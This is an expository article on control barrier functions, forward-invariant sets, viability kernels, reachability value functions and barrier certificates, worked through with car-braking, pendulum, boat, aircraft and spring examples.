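# Control barrier functions and forward-invariant sets as specifications of safe operation

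## Safety as staying inside a set

Control theory is the mathematics of systems that someone can steer, such as vehicles, robots and chemical plants. Engineers often specify safe operation by naming a set of states and requiring that the system, once inside the set, never leaves it. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant. A control barrier function helps keep a system inside the set. The function is positive inside the set and zero on its edge, and at every point some available action stops its value from falling too fast. Engineers have used these functions in cruise control, quadrotors and walking robots, and since 2024 some researchers have tried to apply the idea to language models and AI agents.

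### State, dynamics and input

The state of a system is the list of variables that, together with all future inputs, determines how the system evolves. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state consists of the gap p to the wall, in metres, and the speed v at which the car closes that gap, in metres per second. The gap alone is not enough, because a car 10 m from the wall will move differently at walking pace than at motorway speed. The car's history is not needed, because two cars with the same p and v will move identically if they brake identically from then on.

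An input is a quantity that the driver, or a program driving the car, can choose at each moment. Here the input is the acceleration u, which is negative when the car brakes. The brakes can decelerate this car by at most 5 m/s², so u = −5 is the hardest possible braking. The admissible inputs are the values of u that the car can deliver.

The dynamics are the rule that gives the change of state from the current state and input. With a dot for "rate of change per second", the car's dynamics are

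ṗ = −v, v̇ = u,

for as long as the car is moving; once it has stopped, the brakes hold it still. Control theorists often write such rules in the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x stands for the whole state. For the car, x = (p, v), f(x) = (−v, 0) is the drift with the driver's foot off both pedals, and g(x) = (0, 1) records that the input acts on the speed and not directly on the gap. A computer would usually work with a step-by-step version: every tenth of a second, subtract 0.1·v from the gap and add 0.1·u to the speed.

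A trajectory is the path that the state follows over time. A controller is a rule, u = k(x), that picks the input from the state. For a fixed controller, the starting state determines the trajectory, with an exception that matters below.

### Something bad never happens

The usual definition of safety in this field comes from computer science. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that he needed two kinds of property, with different methods of proof, to show that programs with several processes running at once were correct. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a claim that something must happen. One of his examples is a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills and another empties. The safety property is that the number of messages n never falls below 0 or rises above b. An example of a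 liveness property is that a program eventually finishes.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the difference between safety and liveness exact. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair, so the violation happens at an identifiable point. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be continued so that the property holds. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For "reach the parking space by the wall without touching the wall", the safety property is not touching the wall and the liveness property is reaching the space. The safety property alone does not specify the task, because a car that never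 leaves the garage satisfies it.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a control system that settles at a target state as having a liveness property, and one that stays inside a set as having a safety property. The paper argues that control theory has given safety much less attention than liveness.

Some safety properties depend on the past, so they can be written as "stay inside this set of states" only if the state records the relevant history. For example, a snapshot of who is at the counter doesn't show whether someone broke a first-come-first-served rule by jumping the queue. If the state also includes the order of arrival and a mark for each person already served, the queue-jump can be detected from the state alone. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, notes that any safety property becomes an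 invariant, a statement true in every state of every execution, once one adds suitable variables. The added variables make computation much harder.

### Why "no collision yet" does not specify safe operation

For the car, failure means a collision. The obvious specification is p ≥ 0, and the states that satisfy it form the constraint set, which contains every state that is not itself a failure.

A state can satisfy p ≥ 0 even when a crash is already certain. At p = 10 m and v = 20 m/s, the car needs 4 seconds and 20²/(2·5) = 40 m to stop under full braking, but the wall is only 10 m away. The car hits it after about 0.54 seconds, still travelling at roughly 17 m/s, and every other admissible input makes it hit sooner and harder.

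Alpern and Schneider's definition does not remove the difficulty, because it treats the violation as irreparable only at the impact. In their phrase "no continuation", a continuation can be any sequence of states, physically possible or not, including one in which the car stops dead in a metre. The car's dynamics and the limit on its brakes rule such sequences out. A specification of safe operation therefore has to take both into account and exclude some states that are harmless in themselves.

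Lamport met the same problem with his buffer. Suppose the buffer is full and the filling process has already passed its check for free space. Then 0 ≤ n ≤ b holds, but the next step breaks it. Since he could not prove this condition directly, he attached to each point of the program a stronger condition that implied it and also accounted for each process's progress. He verified that the program starts in a state satisfying these conditions and that every step from such a state leads to another. Computer scientists now use the term "inductive invariant" for a condition that every step preserves. For the car, the desired condition p ≥ 0 is not inductive, so one needs a smaller set of states that lies inside p ≥ 0 and that the dynamics preserve.

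### Forward invariance

A set S is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S for as long as the trajectory exists. The definition applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. Many authors call such a set "positively invariant". *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) uses this term and describes these sets as the continuous-time analogue of inductive invariants.

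To certify safe operation, a set must be forward invariant and lie entirely inside the constraint set. A system that starts in such a set never violates the constraints. Forward invariance alone is not enough, because the set of all states is forward invariant, and so is the set of states in which a car has crashed, if a crashed car cannot recover.

The definition is hard to apply directly because it refers to all trajectories over all future time, and few differential equations have solutions that one can write down. The central result of the subject replaces this requirement on trajectories with a condition on the boundary of the set.

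### Nagumo's theorem

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the theorem that a closed set (one that includes its own boundary) is forward invariant exactly when the flow does not point outward at any point on the boundary. The flow may point inward or run along the boundary.

Engineers mostly use it for sets that a smooth function h describes, S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, with h = 0 on the boundary. Along a trajectory h changes at the rate ḣ = ∇h · ẋ, where the gradient ∇h is the vector of h's slopes in each variable. S is then forward invariant if and only if

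ḣ(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0,

on two conditions: the gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary, and the differential equation has only one solution from each starting state.

The general version of the condition does not need h. It uses a short straight step from a boundary point, equal to ε times the velocity. The flow does not point outward if the distance from S to the end of this step shrinks faster than ε does. For example, if S is a disc of radius 1 and the state circles its rim at speed 1, a step of length 0.01 ends about 0.00005 outside the disc. A step one tenth as long ends about one hundredth as far outside, so the flow runs along the edge.

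Other mathematicians rediscovered the theorem without knowing of Nagumo's paper, most prominently Jean-Michel Bony in 1969 and Haïm Brezis in 1970. Bony used outward-pointing perpendiculars to the set, while Brezis, like Nagumo, used the small-step condition.

If the flow points outward at some boundary point of S, a trajectory that starts there leaves S immediately. To prove the other direction, suppose the flow never points outward, and suppose a trajectory that began inside S has reached a distance D outside it. Let z be the point of S nearest to the trajectory's current position. The velocity at z has no component pointing away from S towards that position. If velocities at nearby points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the points (the Lipschitz condition), the trajectory can move away from S at a speed of at most L·D. D can therefore grow no faster than exponentially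 from its starting value. That value is zero because the trajectory began inside S, so D stays zero and the trajectory never leaves S.

In the car example, the constraint set p ≥ 0 has h = p. On its boundary p = 0, ḣ = −v, which is negative whenever the car is still moving, so the set fails the theorem's test. No controller can change this, because the input u does not appear in ḣ.

Now fix a gentle controller that brakes in proportion to speed, u = −v/4, and start the car at 20 m/s or less, so that it never asks the brakes for more than 5 m/s². Try the set where the speed is at most a quarter of the gap, h = p/4 − v ≥ 0. The gradient is (1/4, −1), which is never zero, and

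ḣ = −v/4 − u = −v/4 + v/4 = 0.

The set is forward invariant. Since v never goes below zero, a car that starts in the set always has p ≥ 4v ≥ 0, so it never hits the wall. The state with 10 m and 20 m/s correctly lies outside, because at 10 m the set permits only 2.5 m/s. The set is conservative, since full braking can stop the car from 10 m/s in 10 m. The set of all recoverable states is considerably larger.

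### Where the boundary test goes wrong

Both conditions on the test matter, and a system with a single variable is enough to show it.

Let ẋ = 1, so that the state moves to the right at constant speed, and let h = −x³, so that the set h ≥ 0 is the half-line x ≤ 0. On the boundary, x = 0, the rate is ḣ = −3x²·1 = 0, which passes the test ḣ ≥ 0. But a state that starts at −1 reaches 0 after one second and then leaves the set. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, gives the mirror image of this example. The test passes because the gradient of h is zero at x = 0, which makes ḣ zero there whatever the velocity. The function h = −x describes the same set but has gradient −1, so ḣ = −1 and the test correctly fails. Anyone who designs h by hand, or trains a neural network to produce it, therefore has to check that its gradient is nonzero on the boundary, as well as checking the sign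 of ḣ.

When solutions are not unique, the test can succeed even though some solutions leave the set. Let ẋ = x^(1/3) and h = −x, so that the set is again x ≤ 0 and the gradient is −1 everywhere. At x = 0 the velocity is zero, so ḣ = 0 and the test succeeds. One solution starting at x = 0 stays there forever, but x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2) also starts at 0, satisfies the same equation, and reaches x = 1 after 1.5 seconds. Infinitely many others stay at zero for any length of time and then leave. The proof fails here because it assumes that the velocities at two nearby points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the points. At a distance of 0.001 from zero the velocity is 0.1, which is 100 times the distance, and this ratio grows without limit closer to zero, so no such L exists.

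This example does not contradict Nagumo's own result. As Ghorbal and Sogokon note, he did not assume unique solutions, and he characterized a weaker property, that at least one solution from each starting point stays in the set, whereas safety requires every solution to stay. Cube roots rarely appear in vehicle models, but a controller that acts only at the boundary can produce an abrupt change of velocity there, and then the Lipschitz condition also fails. Konda and colleagues give this as a reason for imposing conditions away from the boundary as well, as control barrier functions do.

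Ghorbal and Sogokon warn that the derivative test needs care when several inequalities define the set, because its boundary can have corners. They also observe that Nagumo's theorem gives no procedure for checking infinitely many boundary points. For sets and dynamics described by polynomials, they provide algorithms that decide whether the set is invariant without solving the differential equation.

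Even a correct application can leave no margin for error. In *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, Livesay (2025) takes a state that circles the origin, for which the unit disc is forward invariant, and adds a constant sideways push. However small the push, the disc is no longer invariant, because at one point on the rim the push points straight out of the disc. The car has the same weakness because its ḣ was exactly zero. If it starts on the edge of the set, at 80 m and 20 m/s, and the brakes deliver 4 per cent less than the controller commands, it reaches the wall at 0.8 m/s.

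Livesay contrasts the circling state with one that heads for the origin, ẋ = −x. On the rim of the disc, this state moves inward at speed 1, so a push of up to half that size in any direction cannot drive it out. A car can also have such a margin if its controller brakes harder, at u = −0.3v, from a starting speed of at most 16 m/s. Then ḣ = 0.05v, and the set v ≤ p/4 remains invariant with the same weak brakes.

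## Recoverable states and the viability kernel

To find every state from which the car can still avoid the wall, including those outside the gentle controller's set, we must consider all the inputs the car can deliver instead of fixing a controller.

A set is controlled invariant if, from each state in it, some admissible choice of inputs keeps the state in the set forever. Forward invariance, by contrast, concerns the trajectories that one particular controller produces. The boundary test for controlled invariance is therefore weaker. In his lecture slides *Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear System Safety Control*, Choi (2023) requires only that, at every boundary point, at least one admissible input makes ḣ ≥ 0.

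A safe set is a controlled invariant set that lies inside the constraint set. Most constraint sets contain many safe sets. The union of any two is also a safe set, because a state in the union belongs to at least one of them, and the inputs that keep it there also keep it in the union. The same argument applies to the union of all safe sets, which is therefore the largest safe set and is called the viability kernel.

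The viability kernel takes its name from viability theory. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, trace the theory to 1976 and to the title of *Chance and Necessity*, a book by the biologist Jacques Monod. They represent "chance" as a rule with several possible velocities at each state, and "necessity" as the requirement that the state satisfy the constraints at every instant. They meant the theory to cover economies, ecosystems and living organisms as well as machines, so it does not assume that anyone chooses among the velocities.

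### Failed, doomed and recoverable

Failed states lie outside the constraint set, and recoverable states lie in the viability kernel. The remaining states are doomed, meaning that they satisfy the constraints now but every admissible choice of inputs leads to failure later. Aubin (2011) notes in *Viability and Capturability* that Henri Poincaré called the doomed states of a differential equation the shadow of the constraint set.

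A doomed state cannot become recoverable without a failure on the way. If some inputs led from it into the kernel without a failure, those inputs, followed by the ones that keep the state in the kernel, would avoid failure forever, so the state would already have been recoverable. A system therefore loses its safety when it leaves the kernel, even if the failure comes much later. When the dynamics are taken into account, Alpern and Schneider's irreparable moment occurs at this exit rather than at the impact.

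A recoverable state is not necessarily safe under every controller. Aubin defines a stricter set, the invariance kernel, which contains the states from which every admissible choice of inputs respects the constraints forever. If the car can accelerate, its invariance kernel is empty, because a driver can hit the wall from any state. If the car can only brake or coast, the invariance kernel contains only the states in which the car is stationary.

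### The car's stopping distance

Under full braking, a car at speed v stops after v/5 seconds and covers v²/(2·5) metres. This suggests that the kernel is the set p ≥ v²/10. To prove it, let h = p − v²/10. Along any trajectory of the moving car,

ḣ = −v − (v/5)·u = −v·(1 + u/5).

Full braking, u = −5, gives ḣ = 0, so a car that starts with h ≥ 0 and brakes fully keeps h ≥ 0. Since p is never smaller than h, the car never hits the wall. Every state in the set is therefore recoverable.

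Every other state leads to a crash, whatever the input. Suppose h starts at −c, where c is positive. No admissible input makes ḣ positive, so h never rises above −c. Until the car crashes, p ≥ 0, so v² ≥ 10·c. The car therefore never slows below √(10·c) and reaches the wall in finite time.

At 20 m/s, the kernel starts at 40 m, half the distance that the gentle controller's set required. A driver travelling at 20 m/s with 10 m left has h = −30, which is 30 m short of the distance needed to stop.

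Well inside the kernel, the driver can do anything for a short while. On its edge, only full braking keeps the car inside. Aubin's regulation map gives the permissible inputs at each state. In a system that moves in steps, any controller that always picks from these inputs keeps the system in the kernel forever. Aubin warns that this can fail in continuous time, where the controller must be chosen more carefully.

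Engineers often want a margin inside the kernel, but a subset of the kernel need not be controlled invariant. Suppose one keeps only the recoverable states with a gap of at least 5 m. This set includes the state with a 5 m gap and a speed of 7 m/s, since the car needs 4.9 m to stop, but from there no input can keep the gap from falling below 5 m. The set p ≥ 5 + v²/10 does work as a margin, because adding a constant to the required gap does not change ḣ.

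A reasonable-looking constraint set can be much larger than its viability kernel. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a 2 kg mass on top of a 1 m rod, with a motor at the base that can apply at most 3 N·m. The constraints limit the lean angle θ to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and the swing to 0.6 radians per second. Beyond about 0.15 radians, the torque from gravity, 20·sin θ N·m, exceeds the motor's maximum. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians therefore satisfies both constraints, but the motor cannot stop it from falling. A pendulum at 0.25 radians that is swinging back at 0.4 radians per second is recoverable, because its momentum carries it to where the motor can hold it.

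Wabersich and colleagues first build a safe set from a standard stabilising controller, and they call the wide margin between that set and the angle limits conservative. Some of that margin exists because the motor is weak, and no better method could reduce that part.

### Finding the kernel by deletion

For the car, one formula gives the kernel. For most systems nobody knows such a formula, and engineers compute the kernel on a grid. Aubin credits the standard algorithm to Patrick Saint-Pierre. It uses the fact that, in a discrete-time system, a set is controlled invariant exactly when each of its states has at least one successor in the set. The algorithm starts with the whole constraint set and deletes every state from which no input leads to a remaining state. Each deletion can leave other states without a remaining successor, so the algorithm repeats the pass until nothing changes.

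A coarse version of the car problem can be worked by hand. Let the gap be a whole number of cells from 0 to 6 and the speed a whole number from 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step the car moves forward by its current speed, and the driver then raises the speed by one, keeps it, or lowers it by one, within the limits. There are 28 states, and failure is a gap below zero. Lowering the speed always works best for avoiding the wall, so only that input needs checking.

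The first round removes the six states whose speed exceeds their gap, because the next step takes the car through the wall whatever the driver does. The second round removes the state with gap 2 and speed 2, because its best successor has gap 0 and speed 1, which the first round removed. It also removes the states with speed 3 and gaps 3 and 4 for the same kind of reason. The third round removes only the state with gap 5 and speed 3. The fourth removes nothing, and 18 states remain. The table gives the smallest surviving gap at each speed.

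| Speed | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After rounds 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The final column is the coarse car's stopping distance. From speed 3, the car covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells. The continuous formula gives 4.5 cells because a real car slows during each step, while the coarse car keeps its old speed until the step ends.

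When the procedure stops, every remaining state passes the one-step test, so the remaining set is controlled invariant. It is also the largest such set, because the procedure never deletes a state that belongs to a controlled invariant set. Every state in such a set has a successor in the same set, so none of them can be the first deleted. On a finite grid the procedure must stop, since there are only finitely many states to delete.

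The round in which a state is removed is the largest number of steps the driver can last, counting the step that ends in the crash. From gap 5 and speed 3, full braking leads to gap 2 and speed 2, then to gap 0 and speed 1, and then into the wall on the third step. The exit function, in the book's opening chapter, *Overview and Organization*, gives this longest survival time for each state outside the kernel. For the real car at 10 m and 20 m/s, it is 0.54 seconds, the time until the crash under full braking.

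The deletion procedure determines whether a system can survive indefinitely, without computing any trajectories. Simulation cannot establish this because, as Aubin points out, a system that has survived a million steps is not guaranteed to survive the next one. However, the deletion procedure needs a lot of memory. Aubin puts its practical limit at four or five state variables, beyond which the tables become very large.

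Discretizing time can also change the viability kernel. Take a single variable x that must stay between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate ẋ = 5x(1 − x). The rate is zero at both ends, so the whole interval is forward invariant. The similar-looking step rule "next x = 5x(1 − x)" sends x = 0.5 to 1.25, outside the interval. Aubin shows that only a Cantor set of points stays in the interval forever under this rule. Taking short steps at the original rate avoids the problem. With steps of 0.1, the state moves from 0.5 to 0.625, and it never overshoots 1.

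Rounding to grid points introduces a further error, which can lead the computation to count unsafe states as safe. A step from one grid point rarely ends exactly on another, so Aubin's scheme widens the set of successors by a small margin to cover the rounding. Some states then have successors that the real system cannot reach, so the scheme may keep a state near the kernel's edge from which failure is unavoidable. The error shrinks as the grid becomes finer, but a kernel computed on any one grid needs a separate check or a margin before it can be treated as a guarantee of safety.

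### The value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the same set by giving each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let ℓ(x) be the margin of a state, which is positive inside the constraint set, zero on its edge and negative in failed states. For the car, ℓ is the gap p. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the controller chooses the best inputs:

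V(x) = max over inputs of ( min over all future times t of ℓ(x(t)) ).

The kernel is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0. If the calculation for the car continues past the wall, p can become negative. The smallest gap is then the gap when the car stops, so V = p − v²/10, in metres. At 80 m and 20 m/s, V is 40, and at 10 m and 20 m/s it is −30.

V satisfies the following equation at every state:

min { ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) } = 0.

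The term ℓ − V is the current margin minus the smallest margin to come. It cannot be negative, because the minimum includes the present. The other term is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory under the best input. It cannot be negative either, since the best input keeps the achievable margin from shrinking.

The outer minimum is zero, so at least one of the terms is zero at each state. If ℓ = V, the system is now at its closest approach to failure. If ℓ is larger than V, the closest approach lies ahead, and the best input keeps V constant until the system reaches it. The car's V satisfies this condition because ℓ − V = v²/10 is never negative and the largest possible rate of change of V is −v·(1 − 5/5) = 0.

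This equation alone does not determine V. The constant function V = −1000 also satisfies it wherever the margin exceeds −1000, since the gradient of a constant is zero. Solvers avoid the problem by starting from a horizon of zero seconds and lengthening it. Let V(x, τ) be the smallest margin within the next τ seconds under the best inputs. Then V(x, 0) = ℓ(x), and

min { ℓ(x) − V(x, τ), −∂V/∂τ + max over u of ∇V(x, τ)·(f(x) + g(x)u) } = 0.

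The new term, −∂V/∂τ, is the rate at which V falls as the horizon τ grows. For the car, V(x, τ) = p − vτ + 2.5τ² until the car stops, after which V no longer depends on τ. Lengthening the horizon corresponds to another round of deletion. Wabersich and colleagues compute the pendulum's kernel this way, with a horizon long enough for the result to stop changing.

V can lack a gradient at some states, such as those from which steering left and steering right around an obstacle are equally good. Mathematicians then use a weaker notion of solution that doesn't require a gradient everywhere. Unlike the kernel alone, V also ranks the states from which failure is unavoidable, and safety filters can use it to decide when to override another controller.

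### Disturbances as an opponent

So far the inputs alone have determined the trajectory, but wind, slopes and worn brakes also affect real systems. Engineers can assign probabilities to these disturbances, or they can require the system to stay safe under every disturbance within stated limits. For the stricter option, Yu, in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, describes a two-player game in which the disturbance tries to steer the system into failure and the controller tries to steer it away. A controller that wins against the worst disturbance within the limits also wins against any other, so the guarantee holds whether or not the real disturbance acts like an opponent.

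In the equation for V, the best rate over inputs becomes the best rate over inputs against the worst disturbance d:

max over u of ( min over d of ∇V·ẋ ),

where ẋ now depends on both u and d. This version bears the name of Rufus Isaacs as well as those of Hamilton and Jacobi. Suppose the car's brakes, on a wet road, deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s² at full pedal. The worst case is 4 throughout, so the kernel shrinks to p ≥ v²/8, which is 50 m at 20 m/s. Between 40 m and 50 m the car may still stop, but no driver can guarantee it.

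Aubin defines the guaranteed viability kernel as the set of states from which there is an input that keeps the system within its constraints forever under every disturbance. This kernel can be much smaller if "input" means a schedule fixed in advance than if it means a rule that responds to the state.

Suppose a boat is in a channel 18 m wide. Its thruster can push it sideways at up to 1 m/s, and a current can push it at up to 1 m/s towards either edge. A helmsman who watches the boat's position can thrust inwards at full power whenever it touches an edge. The current can at most cancel this thrust, so the boat never leaves the channel, and the whole channel is controlled invariant.

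If the helmsman must choose a timetable of thrusts beforehand, then for any timetable, steady leftward and rightward currents lead to positions 2t metres apart after t seconds. Beyond 9 seconds the positions are more than 18 m apart, so at least one is outside the channel. No starting position is safe against both currents, so the kernel is empty.

An intermediate case is a helmsman who sees the position but can reset the thruster only every 10 seconds. If the helmsman learns the current for the next 10 seconds only after the reset, the same argument applies, because the two possible positions end up 20 m apart. If the helmsman knows the current before each reset, the thruster can cancel it and the whole channel is safe again.

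The three helmsmen have the same boat, thruster and current, and only their information differs. A kernel computed for a well-informed controller does not guarantee safety for one that acts before it sees the disturbance. Reachability calculations therefore usually allow the disturbance to depend on the controller's input at the same instant. When control is continuous and the effects of input and disturbance add, as thrust and current do for the boat, this does not make the kernel smaller, because the worst current at any instant does not depend on the thrust.

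### An aircraft with finite fuel

An obvious specification for an aircraft in flight, that it never touch the ground, has an empty viability kernel. The state includes the fuel level, and the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel and come down whatever the pilot does. *Overview and Organization* calls a constraint set with an empty kernel a repeller. The deletion procedure would remove every state, including those in which the aircraft has a full tank and is near an open runway.

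The calculation is correct, but the specification is wrong because a flight is supposed to end. The aircraft should reach a runway without crashing first, which control engineers call a reach-avoid specification. The states from which some choice of inputs achieves this form what Aubin calls the capture basin of the target.

Suppose a light aircraft cruises at 200 km/h and burns 20 litres an hour, so it covers 10 km per litre. Ignoring climb and glide, it can reach a runway d km away if it has at least d/10 litres of fuel, so 30 litres is enough for any runway within 300 km. If the opponent can impose a headwind of up to 50 km/h, the guaranteed distance falls to 225 km. An aircraft with 30 litres left and its only runway 250 km away would land safely in still air, but it is already outside the guaranteed set.

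"Reach the runway" is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and "do not crash first" is a safety property. Finite fuel makes the two nearly equivalent. Aubin distinguishes the capture basin from a larger set, the viability kernel with a target, which contains the states from which the system can respect the constraints either for ever or until it reaches the target. An aircraft with unlimited fuel could satisfy this weaker requirement by circling for ever. Aubin proves that the two sets coincide when the system cannot stay within the constraints and outside the target for ever. An aircraft with finite fuel meets this condition because it cannot circle for ever, so if it never crashes, it must eventually land.

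The method also works for more complex problems than this one. Aubin and colleagues apply a capture-basin algorithm to a landing aircraft, and *Overview and Organization* works through the example of a ship that must pass two obstacles to reach a harbour, in a wind that is stronger in mid-channel than near the banks. The algorithm finds the positions from which the ship can reach the harbour and, for positions where sinking is certain, the longest it can stay afloat.

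### How far ahead to look

Many practical methods check only that a system can avoid failure for the next few seconds. Choi calls the states that pass this check a finite-time viability kernel. It always contains the true kernel, along with any states from which failure is unavoidable but can be delayed past the horizon. For the car at 20 m/s, the table gives the smallest gap that passes the check at each horizon and the speed at which the car hits the wall if it starts from that gap and brakes fully.

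| Horizon | Smallest gap that passes | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 s or more | 40 m | 0 |

The answer stops changing at 4 seconds because the car can stop from 20 m/s in that time, and a stopped car stays stopped. To guarantee that a system with a safe resting state can stay safe forever, it is enough to show that it can reach that state within a fixed time without failing on the way. This is a reach-avoid problem. Predictive controllers, which plan a short sequence of inputs and then replan, use the same idea. Choi notes that each plan must end in a controlled invariant set, since otherwise the controller may later have no acceptable plan.

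The pendulum has no such resting state. It needs no torque when exactly upright, but the slightest push topples it unless the motor responds. Its kernel is not empty, but the guarantee holds only while the motor and controller keep working. The stopped car, by contrast, stays safe even after its computer crashes. The aircraft has no resting state in the air and cannot stay up indefinitely. Its finite-time kernel shrinks to nothing as the horizon grows from one hour to ten, so safety over a finite horizon does not guarantee safety for all future time.

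Whether it is safe to stay at rest also depends on what else is moving. A car stopped on a level crossing is safe only until a train comes. To express this, one has to add the train's position and speed to the state and treat its timetable as a disturbance. In this model, standing still on the crossing is no longer controlled invariant. A car in slow traffic then belongs to the kernel only if it can stop before the rails or has enough room beyond them to clear the crossing.

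## Barrier certificates: proving that a system never reaches failure

The deletion procedure and the value function classify every state, so they need a table that covers the whole state space. An engineer who has already fixed the controller often needs to know only whether the system can get from certain starting states to certain failures. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, showed that a single function, which they called a barrier certificate, can answer this question without a table or any computed trajectories.

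### The conditions and the proof

Let ẋ = f(x) be the dynamics with the controller in place. The engineer names a set of initial states and a failure set. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B for which

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 at every failure state,
- Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state.

Suppose a trajectory led from an initial state to a failure state. B would be at most 0 at the start and positive at the end. Since B is differentiable, Ḃ would have to be positive at some moment in between. The condition on Ḃ rules this out, so no such trajectory exists, however long the system runs.

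As an example, take a weight on a spring with friction. Let x₁ be its displacement from rest and x₂ its velocity, with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂. The weight starts somewhere in the unit disc, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and it fails if x₁ reaches 2. Try B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. It is at most 0 in the disc and at least 3 wherever x₁ ≥ 2. Its rate of change is

Ḃ = 2x₁·x₂ + 2x₂·(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂²,

which is never positive. The weight therefore never reaches 2. In physical terms, B is twice the energy of the weight and spring, minus 1, and friction can only remove energy.

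If a disturbance d affects the dynamics, Ḃ must be at most 0 for every value d can take. Prajna and Jadbabaie apply this condition to a spring that weakens as it stretches, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + (p/3)x₁³ − x₂, where p is an unknown constant between 0.9 and 1.1. The starting states fill a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the failure states fill a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). For p = 1, the starting disc contains an unstable equilibrium at x₁ = √3. A trajectory that starts very close to this point can stay near it for arbitrarily long, so simulations of any fixed length miss some later behavior. A single certificate of degree four covers all these trajectories for every value of p.

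The disturbance can also represent an unknown controller. In another of their examples, they asked whether any controller whose output carries no more energy than its input could steer a three-variable system from one small ball to another without leaving a larger ball. They treated the target ball as the failure set and found a certificate, which proves that no such controller exists.

The "hybrid systems" in the paper's title combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off. The certificate for such a system consists of one function for each mode. Each function must satisfy the three conditions in its own mode, and no switch may take the state from B ≤ 0 in the old mode to B > 0 in the new one. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, reports that the method succeeded on a NASA life-support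 system with six modes and ten continuous variables, about twice as many variables as Aubin considered practical for tables.

### Which set is invariant

A certificate proves that the set where B ≤ 0 is forward invariant. For the weight on the spring, this set is the unit disc. The constraint set x₁ < 2 is not invariant, because a weight at x₁ = 1.9 moving outward at speed 3 passes 2 almost at once. In their history of the subject, Ames and colleagues identify the invariant set as the complement of the failure set, which is correct only if B is positive on the failure set and nowhere else.

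In the spring example, the initial set is also invariant. *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2019) gives a case in which it is not. The dynamics are ẋ₁ = −10x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁, the system starts in the unit disc, and failure means x₂ > 2. The function B = x₁²/10 + x₂² − 1 has Ḃ = 0 everywhere, so trajectories follow ellipses. A trajectory starting at (0, 1) leaves the unit disc and reaches x₁ = −3.16. One starting at (1, 2), which satisfies the constraint x₂ ≤ 2, violates it immediately. The elliptical region B ≤ 0 contains the disc and lies inside the constraint set. It is invariant, although neither the disc nor the constraint set is.

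Any invariant set that contains the initial states and excludes the failure states is enough to prove that the system never reaches failure. Prajna contrasts this approach with methods that look for the smallest invariant set containing the initial states. That set can be very hard to find, and the smallest one with a simple formula may overlap the failure set even when another set with a simple formula does not.

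### Weaker conditions on the rate of change

The proof doesn't need Ḃ ≤ 0 at every state, and requiring it excludes some natural choices of B. Suppose a heater brings a room towards 20 °C, with Ṫ = 0.1·(20 − T) degrees per minute. The room starts between 10 and 15 °C, and 30 °C counts as failure. The obvious candidate, B = T − 25, fails the condition because it rises by 1 degree per minute at 10 °C. A less obvious function, equal to 0 up to 20 °C and (T − 20)² above it, satisfies the condition.

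The original paper also gives a version that requires Ḃ ≤ 0 only where B = 0. As printed, this version does not guarantee safety, because the gradient of B may vanish on that set, as it did for h = −x³ under ẋ = 1. Suppose the dynamics are the same, the system starts at x ≤ −1, and failure is x ≥ 1. Then B = x³ satisfies all the conditions, yet the state travels from −1 to 1.

Researchers have repaired the condition in several ways. Prajna's thesis requires Ḃ to be strictly negative where B = 0, so that B is falling where it would have to rise for a trajectory to leave the set B ≤ 0. Maghenem and Sanfelice review two other repairs in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*. One keeps Ḃ ≤ 0 on the boundary but also requires, as Nagumo's theorem does, a nonzero gradient there and Lipschitz dynamics. The other requires Ḃ ≤ 0 throughout a thin band just outside the set. It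 needs neither of those assumptions, because a trajectory can leave the set only by raising B from 0 to a positive value inside the band. The function T − 25 satisfies all three conditions, and x³ satisfies none.

The strong condition is still used because it makes the search for a certificate easier. If two functions satisfy it, so does every weighted average of them. The certificates therefore form a convex set, and efficient optimisation methods exist for such sets. With a condition that applies only on the boundary, each candidate B has its own boundary, so an average of two certificates may not be a certificate.

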